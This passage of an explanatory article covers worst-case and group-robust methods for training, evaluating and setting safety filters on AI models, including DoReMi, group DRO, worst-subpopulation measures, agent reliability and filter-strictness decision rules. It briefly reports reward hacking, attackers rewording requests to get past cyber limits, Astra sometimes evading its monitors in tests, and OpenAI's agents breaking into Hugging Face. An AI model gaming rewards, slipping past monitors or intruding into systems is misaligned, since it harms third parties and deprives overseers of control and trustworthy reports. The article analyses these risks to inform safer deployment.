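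DoReMi, which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues published in 2023, weights data sources by excess loss, a practical stand-in for regret, instead of by loss itself. It trains a small reference model on an initial mix, then trains a second small model with group DRO, raising the weight of sources where this model's loss is furthest above the reference model's. Suppose the second model's loss is 3.1 on forum posts and 1.9 on code, and the reference model's is 3.0 and 1.5. Ordinary group DRO would give more weight to forum posts, but DoReMi gives more weight to code, where the excess is 0.4 instead of 0.1. The developers then average the weights over the whole run and use them as the mix for an ordinary training run of a much larger model.

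Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to set the mix of training data for one with 8 billion. Compared with the dataset's default mix, average accuracy on a set of test tasks rose by 6.5 points, and the model reached the default's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. It also predicted text from every source better, including sources whose share had fallen. The worst-case method did not reduce average performance here, presumably because the default mix was far from the best one.

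In 2024, however, Mayee Chen and colleagues compared several methods for setting the mix, including DoReMi, and found that none consistently beat giving every source an equal share. Simple balancing was similarly hard to improve on with Waterbirds.

### Human preferences and reasoning

After this first stage, developers often train a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. People disagree, so a model that fits the average judgement may suit a minority badly. Group-robust versions of this training give more weight to the groups whose preferences the model fits worst. According to *RLHF* (2025), a survey of these methods, one version narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served demographic groups by 34%, with the same average win rate as the standard method. But a gap can also narrow because the best-served group does worse, so the worst-served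 group's own score would be more informative.

Reinforcement learning is also common at this stage. In one popular method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the average for that prompt. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds group DRO to GRPO for mathematics problems. The method groups problems by how often the model has recently solved them in at least one of eight attempts, and moves a problem to another group as the model improves. One version changes the groups' weights. Another keeps the weights fixed but gives some groups more attempts, while the total number of attempts stays the same.

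Three sizes of the Qwen3 model were tested on six benchmarks. The table gives the average score over the six and the score on the hardest, the AIME mathematics competition.

| Model size | GRPO, average | GRPO, hardest | Changed weights, average | Changed weights, hardest | Changed attempts, average | Changed attempts, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 25.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 6.9% | 30.0% | 7.5% |
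| 4 billion | 38.0% | 11.3% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 43.5% | 14.0% |
| 8 billion | 43.6% | 14.4% | 46.9% | 16.0% | 46.1% | 15.6% |

Both versions raised the average more than the lowest score. With changed weights, the gains on AIME were seven or eight more correct answers out of 480. The figures also come from each run's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), which can overstate the performance of a method whose results fluctuate more. In a separate small study on the MATH benchmark, accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with the new form.

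The method probably does not focus training on the worst group. Panaganti and colleagues weight each group by its training loss, which they calculate from comparisons between answers. These comparisons add up to zero for every problem, so just after the model has written its answers, the loss contains only a penalty for drifting away from the original model. A high loss therefore need not mean that the model often fails. In their charts, much of the extra weight went to problems that the model had recently solved in 60% to 90% of its sets of eight attempts, not to those it almost never solved. The method seems to select problems of suitable difficulty more than it prepares the model for the worst case, which would explain why average performance rose.

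*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies the same cancellation when the uncertain part is the reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. A model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the operator might want to train against the worst plausible reward model. But if the objective adds up the comparisons for a prompt, the total is zero under every reward model, and the worst case gives no guidance. The paper instead considers each answer separately. It uses the lowest score from any plausible reward model for an answer that looks better than average, and the highest for one that looks worse. This is more cautious than ordinary robust optimisation because each answer is scored with its own worst-case reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from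 Human Feedback* (2026) applies worst-case regret to the same kind of training.

### Lower scores for everyone

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for making some people worse off without making anyone better off. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that many methods for fair machine learning do this, because they reward equality between groups regardless of how it is achieved. In 2022, Dominik Zietlow and colleagues found that several such methods for image classifiers lowered accuracy in every group, and most in the groups where it had been highest.

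A worst-group objective is less open to this objection than a target for the gap between groups, because harming the best-served group doesn't improve the worst-group score. But it doesn't prevent such harm. A model with error rates of 5% in the first group and 30% in the second scores the same as one with 25% and 30%. If mislabelled records make 30% the lowest possible error rate in the second group, group DRO may keep adding weight there while the first group's error rate rises without any benefit to the second.

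In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on MultiNLI, sampling small groups more often lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.2% and worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%. The second drop is within the margin of error, but the change clearly didn't help the rare groups. Group DRO lowered average accuracy nearly as much, to 81.4%, but raised worst-group accuracy to 77.7%. An operator needs both figures to tell these outcomes apart, and preferably the accuracy for every group.

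In 2020, Natalia Martinez, Martin Bertran and Guillermo Sapiro proposed a refinement called minimax Pareto fairness. It restricts the choice to Pareto-optimal models, for which no available alternative is better for one group without being worse for another. Among these, it selects the model whose worst group does best. In the example above, this rules out the model with error rates of 25% and 30%.

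Minimizing the highest group error rate would mean choosing a model with error rates of 29% and 29.9% over one with 5% and 30%, because the second group gains a tenth of a point. Since that group benefits, this isn't levelling down, but few operators would want to defend the choice to the first group. Capping the share of cases that the second group is assumed to make up avoids this result. With a cap of 80%, the model with error rates of 5% and 30% has a worst-case average error rate of 25%, compared with 29.7% for the other.

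## Choosing models and safeguard settings for AI systems in use

An operator that buys or downloads a finished model has no say in how it was trained, but it still has to choose between candidates and set the filters around them. It usually starts by comparing their average scores on test records. An average can hide a group that the model serves badly, and checking one attribute at a time may not reveal that group either. Suppose a diagnostic model has these error rates in four groups of equal size:

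| Age | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 4% | 16% |
| 50 and over | 16% | 4% |

The error rate is 10% in both age groups and at both hospitals, but half the patients face four times the error rate of the other half. Only a breakdown by both age and hospital shows this difference.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, propose a measure that doesn't require a list of groups. The operator chooses some attributes Z, such as age and hospital, and a minimum share α. The measure is the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least α of the data and that the attributes can pick out:

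W(α) = max over such subpopulations of the average of μ(Z), where μ(Z) = E[loss | Z]

W is the conditional value at risk of μ(Z), so the operator can compute it by sorting patients by their group's average loss and averaging over the worst share α. In the example, W is 16% for any α up to one half. When α is three quarters, W is 12%, because a third of that subpopulation has an error rate of 4%.

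The measure uses group averages because individual losses contain noise. If a model makes random mistakes on 10% of everyone's cases, the worst tenth of individual cases has an error rate of 100%, even though the error rate is 10% for every group of patients.

Test records contain individual losses but not μ(Z), so Li and colleagues split the records into two parts. They use one part to fit a second model that predicts the loss from the attributes. On the other part, they average the predictions over the share α of records with the highest predicted losses, then correct for the difference between predicted and actual losses. The result is roughly the average actual loss in the subpopulation that the second model predicts to be worst.

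An operator that cannot settle on a share can instead set a limit on the loss and find the smallest share at which W stays within it. In the example, a limit of 12% gives a share of three quarters. This is a poor result because the model's loss could exceed the limit for a group containing half the patients.

Li and colleagues applied the measure to dosing for warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. They compared four models that predict the dose from patient records, using data from 4,788 patients. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex ones, even on the worst 5%, so an operator could safely keep the simplest model. But all four did much worse on small subpopulations, with losses up to six times the average, so switching between them would not have solved that problem.

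In another test, the measure did change which model was chosen. Li and colleagues compared four models at recognising types of land use in satellite images from before 2014, then checked them on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Accuracy, earlier images | Loss, earlier images | Loss, later images | Loss, later images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
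| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on the earlier images, while the other three models were tied on accuracy. CLIP WiSE-FT, which builds on a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text, did best on the worst-subpopulation measure. On the later images, it had a slightly lower average loss than DenseNet IRM and a much lower loss in Africa. Li and colleagues included CLIP because earlier studies had found it robust, which made this a favourable test. Even the best choice classified only 38% of the later African images correctly.

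### The lowest of many noisy scores

A simpler method is to score every slice of the test data and compare models by their lowest score. This can mislead badly when the slices are small. Suppose a model has no weak slice and is right 90% of the time in each of 50 slices. With 100 test records per slice, each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the lowest of the 50 will be about 83% on average. With 25 records per slice, the lowest will be about 75%.

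A model's lowest score tends to fall as the operator checks more slices, which makes the model look worse. A model that is right only 85% of the time, tested on five slices of 1,000 records each, would have a lowest score of about 84% and could seem better than a more accurate model tested on more slices.

*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) confirms that subgroup scores from real test data can be far too high or too low by chance, and reports smaller errors with synthetic test records. But synthetic records depend on a model of the data, which may be poor for rare groups. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient subgroups, also found its estimates imprecise, because some groups had few patients and few of the medical events the models were predicting. It adds that the best achievable score differs between groups.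 Comparing regrets instead of scores would account for these differences.

An operator can reduce the effect of bad luck on the worst slice's score by picking the slice that performs worst in one half of the test data and measuring it in the other half. Bad luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second. However, the new score is more likely to be too favourable, because the slice that looked worst in the first half may not be the worst overall.

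### Different wordings and repeated runs

Users of a language model can put the same request in many ways. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, tested seven models that developers have since replaced. They collected ten rewordings of each request, written by GPT-4 and checked by people, and scored the answers by their estimated chance of beating GPT-4's answer. For each request they recorded the average score over all eleven wordings, the worst and the best, and then averaged each of these over the requests. These are the results for three of the models:

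| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2% | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7b | 29.6% | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5% | 20.0% | 5.4% | 39.9% |

Gemma has a slightly better average, and Llama has a slightly better worst case. The range between the worst and best scores probably overstates the effect of wording, because the lowest of eleven scores also reflects any chance variation in the answers and in the judge's ratings, just as a minimum over slices does.

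The worst wording was hard to predict. It was the same for the two Gemma models on 13% of requests, compared with the 9% expected by chance with eleven wordings. An operator therefore can't test every model with a single list of bad wordings.

AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases, can also give different results when they repeat an identical task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks (a benchmark called GAIA) and 26 customer-service tasks (τ-bench). The models' release dates ran from early 2024 to mid-2026. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, their score for consistency is

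consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

Suppose one agent always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others, while a second has a 60% chance of completing any task on each attempt. Their average scores are equal. On a task drawn at random, the first has a 60% chance of succeeding five times in a row, and the second has an 8% chance. An operator that can't check results should prefer the first agent and keep it away from the tasks it fails. If checking is easy, the second is more useful, because at least one of its five attempts will succeed 99% of the time.

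With only five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time at random gets an average consistency score of 0.2, when ideally it would score 0.

Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when a request was merely reworded. The models' stated confidence had become better calibrated, but on GAIA it was no better than before at separating successes from failures.

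They left safety out of their overall reliability score, on the grounds that an average would hide rare but catastrophic failures. Their separate safety score has a milder form of the same weakness, because it multiplies the probability of breaking a rule by the average severity. An agent that causes serious harm in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that breaks a minor rule in 4% of them. An operator that treats safety as a hard constraint should therefore set limits directly on serious violations.

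*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this kind of separation, with minimum acceptable results that the operator sets before the runs begin. This is satisficing with several pass marks, which have to allow for chance. An agent with a 99% success rate on every task, run five times on each of 26 tasks, will fail at least once 73% of the time. A "no failures" rule would usually reject it, and more runs would make rejection more likely.

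How strict to be also depends on whether a person reviews the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks what it does.

### Setting a filter when the share of harmful requests is unknown

After choosing a model, the operator may add a filter that refuses harmful requests. A stricter setting misses fewer harmful requests but wrongly refuses more harmless ones. The operator can estimate both error rates in tests, but it is much harder to know before release what share of requests will be harmful.

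In this invented example, a missed harmful request costs 100, a wrong refusal costs 1, and the harmful share h lies between 0.01% and 2%. The operator's best estimate is 0.05%. The cost per 1,000 requests is

1,000 × [ h × miss rate × 100 + (1 − h) × wrong-refusal rate ]

With the medium setting and a harmful share of 2%, the filter receives 20 harmful requests and misses one, for a loss of 100. It also refuses an average of 19.6 of the 980 harmless requests, which brings the total loss to 119.6.

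| Setting | Wrong refusals | Misses | Cost at 0.01% | Cost at 0.05% | Cost at 2% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8% | 1% | 80.1 | 80.5 | 98.4 | 73.1 |
| Medium | 2% | 5% | 20.5 | 22.5 | 119.6 | 21.2 |
| Loose | 0.5% | 20% | 7.0 | 15.0 | 404.9 | 306.5 |

The strict setting has the lowest worst-case cost, the medium one has the smallest maximum regret, and the loose one has the lowest expected cost at the estimated share. Each cost is a straight line in h, so checking the two ends of the range is enough to find the largest regret.

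The loose setting has the lowest cost when the harmful share, h, is below 0.1%, the medium setting when h is between 0.1% and about 1.5%, and the strict setting when h is higher. An operator that minimises expected cost needs only the average of its beliefs about h. If it thinks h is probably 0.01% but sees a 5% chance that h is 2%, the average is about 0.11%, so it should choose the medium setting. The chance that h is 2% would have to reach about 74% before the strict setting had the lowest expected cost.

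The loss from a miss is often as uncertain as the harmful share. The next table keeps the loss from a wrong refusal at 1 and shows which setting each rule selects as the loss from a miss changes.

| Rule | Loose | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-case cost | Below 4.9 | 4.9 to 73.5 | Above 73.5 |
| Smallest maximum regret | Below 9.9 | 9.9 to 163 | Above 163 |
| Lowest expected cost at 0.05% | Below 200 | 200 to 3,000 | Above 3,000 |

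If a miss is as bad as 100 wrong refusals, the three rules select three different settings. They all select the strict setting if it is as bad as 5,000, and the loose one if it is as bad as 3. People who disagree about a filter may therefore be disagreeing about how much harm a miss does, and changing the decision rule won't settle that.

A better filter can also make the three rules agree. If the operator could get a filter with 1% wrong refusals and 3% misses, all three would select it at a miss cost of 100. OpenAI claims a similar improvement in its *Safety overview* (2026), which says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones.

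The miss rate can change after release because attackers look for wordings that get through. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around its limits on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests measure resistance to known methods of attack, so an operator can't assume the miss rate will also be 8.5% for ordinary harmful requests or untried methods.

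### Different limits for different users

A single setting applies to everyone, including people who are very unlikely to misuse the system. Suppose 0.5% of all requests are harmful. The medium setting then has the lowest loss of any single setting, at 44.9 per 1,000 requests. Suppose also that the operator can identify a group of accounts that sends 50 of every 1,000 requests, including 4.5 of the 5 harmful ones. Using the strict setting for those accounts and the loose one for everyone else reduces the loss to 22.9 per 1,000 requests.

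But if all malicious users switched to ordinary accounts, the cost would rise to 108.4, more than twice the cost of using the medium setting for everyone.

OpenAI's Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk, while OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security teams more access. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* describes two Daybreak tiers: Daybreak Blue offers general models for work such as responding to attacks, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for finding and confirming security flaws.

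The difference between the tiers can be large. In testing reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, the version available with Daybreak Blue approval answered only 2%, and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%.

When Astra came out, OpenAI limited the model's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and said that Daybreak Blue users would follow. On 5 November 2026 it introduced a separate model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which is a version of Astra for authorised security research. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that selected Daybreak Red customers received it first and that the other approved customers would follow over the coming weeks. OpenAI also added checks that the model's behaviour matches what each user is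 authorised to do.

Unlike the filter example, these cases raise the problem that some wrong refusals do more harm than others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An architect at the security company Illumio told ITPro that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the incident. Refusing a defender in the middle of an attack could easily do more than 1 unit of harm on a scale where a miss does 100.

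Some researchers also object that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely available models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). If those models give attackers the same help, failing to block a harmful request adds little harm, and the case for a strict setting is weaker. The objection is much weaker if the restricted model is much more capable than the freely available ones.

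### Falling back to another model

An operator can also send suspicious requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. A harmless user then gets a weaker answer, and a harmful user gets help that is less dangerous. Suppose this reduces the loss from wrongly flagging a harmless request from 1 to 0.2, but raises the loss from each harmful request the filter catches from 0 to 1.

| Setting, with fallback | Cost at 0.01% | Cost at 0.05% | Cost at 2% | Largest regret |
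|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16.2 | 17.0 | 55.5 | 13.1 |
| Medium | 4.6 | 7.0 | 122.9 | 67.4 |
| Loose | 3.1 | 11.4 | 417.0 | 361.5 |

With fallback, minimax regret selects the strict setting instead of the medium one, and expected cost selects medium instead of loose, because stricter settings now do less damage when few requests are harmful. At the estimated harmful share of 0.05%, the price of robustness for the strict setting falls from 65.5 to 10.0.

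The advantage depends on how harmless the second model is. If each harmful request it answers causes a loss of more than about 3.2, then at the high end of the range the operator would do better to keep the strict setting and refuse.

For Astra, OpenAI describes a different way to reduce the disruption from a wrong flag. If a monitor that looks for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If software calls the model directly, the task stops. Human review therefore helps when somebody is present, but not when an unattended process has been running overnight.

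### Staged release and monitoring

An operator that releases a system in stages can start with a cautious setting and change it after seeing real requests. OpenAI says it expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and that it would keep adjusting them.

Anthropic, another developer, expanded access to its Mythos Preview model in steps. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) says that the model went first to about a dozen partners, then to about 40 more organisations, and by June to 150. The post also says that outsiders gained access in the meantime, so an early stage may be less restricted than the developer intends.

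Early users quickly reveal how often a filter interferes with legitimate work. They are a poor guide to the share of harmful requests in later stages, because the developer chose them for being trustworthy. Moving from vetted partners to the public is a distribution shift, so a harmful share near zero among the partners could rise after public release.

Better evidence comes from reviewing a random sample of requests from the population that the filter serves. The sample has to include requests that the filter allowed. In the original example, without fallback, each reduction in the upper end of the range changes what the rules select:

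| Highest possible harmful share | Worst-case cost | Minimax regret | Expected cost at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.48% | Strict | Medium | Loose |
| 0.19% to 1.48% | Medium | Medium | Loose |
| 0.10% to 0.19% | Medium | Loose | Loose |
| Below 0.10% | Loose | Loose | Loose |

If reviewers find no harmful requests in a random sample of 3,000, the 95% upper limit on the share is just under 0.1%, which is low enough for all three rules to agree. An operator whose true share is 0.05% would have only a 22% chance of finding none in a sample that size, so it should plan for a larger sample. Finding 10 harmful requests in 20,000 would put the upper limit at about 0.085%.

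That calculation assumes the reviewers recognise every harmful request. If they catch only half, finding none in a sample of 3,000 is consistent with a harmful share of up to 0.2%, and the medium setting again has both the lowest worst-case cost and the lowest maximum regret. The limit also applies only to the period sampled, and may not hold next month, especially if a looser setting attracts people who want to misuse the system.

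OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools for outside customers, mainly to detect the model itself acting without authority. This monitoring can also miss cases. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that it broke safety restrictions less often. A low number of flags is therefore encouraging, but it leaves more uncertainty about how often Astra acts without authority than the same number from a more reliable monitor would.

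### Which decision rules developers state

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The same condition also applies during development if a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, as Astra did for cybersecurity. This is a form of satisficing, since safeguards have to meet a standard before release and the model's benefits can't make up for inadequate safeguards.

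The word "sufficiently" leaves the threshold to judgement. An internal advisory group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards met the standard.

Readers have to infer any other rule from the company's actions. In August 2026, OpenAI suspected but had not confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it paused internal work that could not meet stricter controls. OpenAI compared this with June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. Both times, it prepared for the worse possibility before the evidence was complete, as an operator using maximin would.

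But an operator that minimises expected loss could have done the same if it thought a mistake would be very harmful. In the filter example, all three rules lead to the strict setting once a miss is worse than 3,000 wrong refusals. Stricter limits for higher-risk accounts don't show which rule was used either, because a higher harmful share can justify a stricter setting even if the operator only minimises expected loss. To tell the rules apart, an outsider would need to know how bad OpenAI thinks a miss is and what range of harmful shares it planned for.
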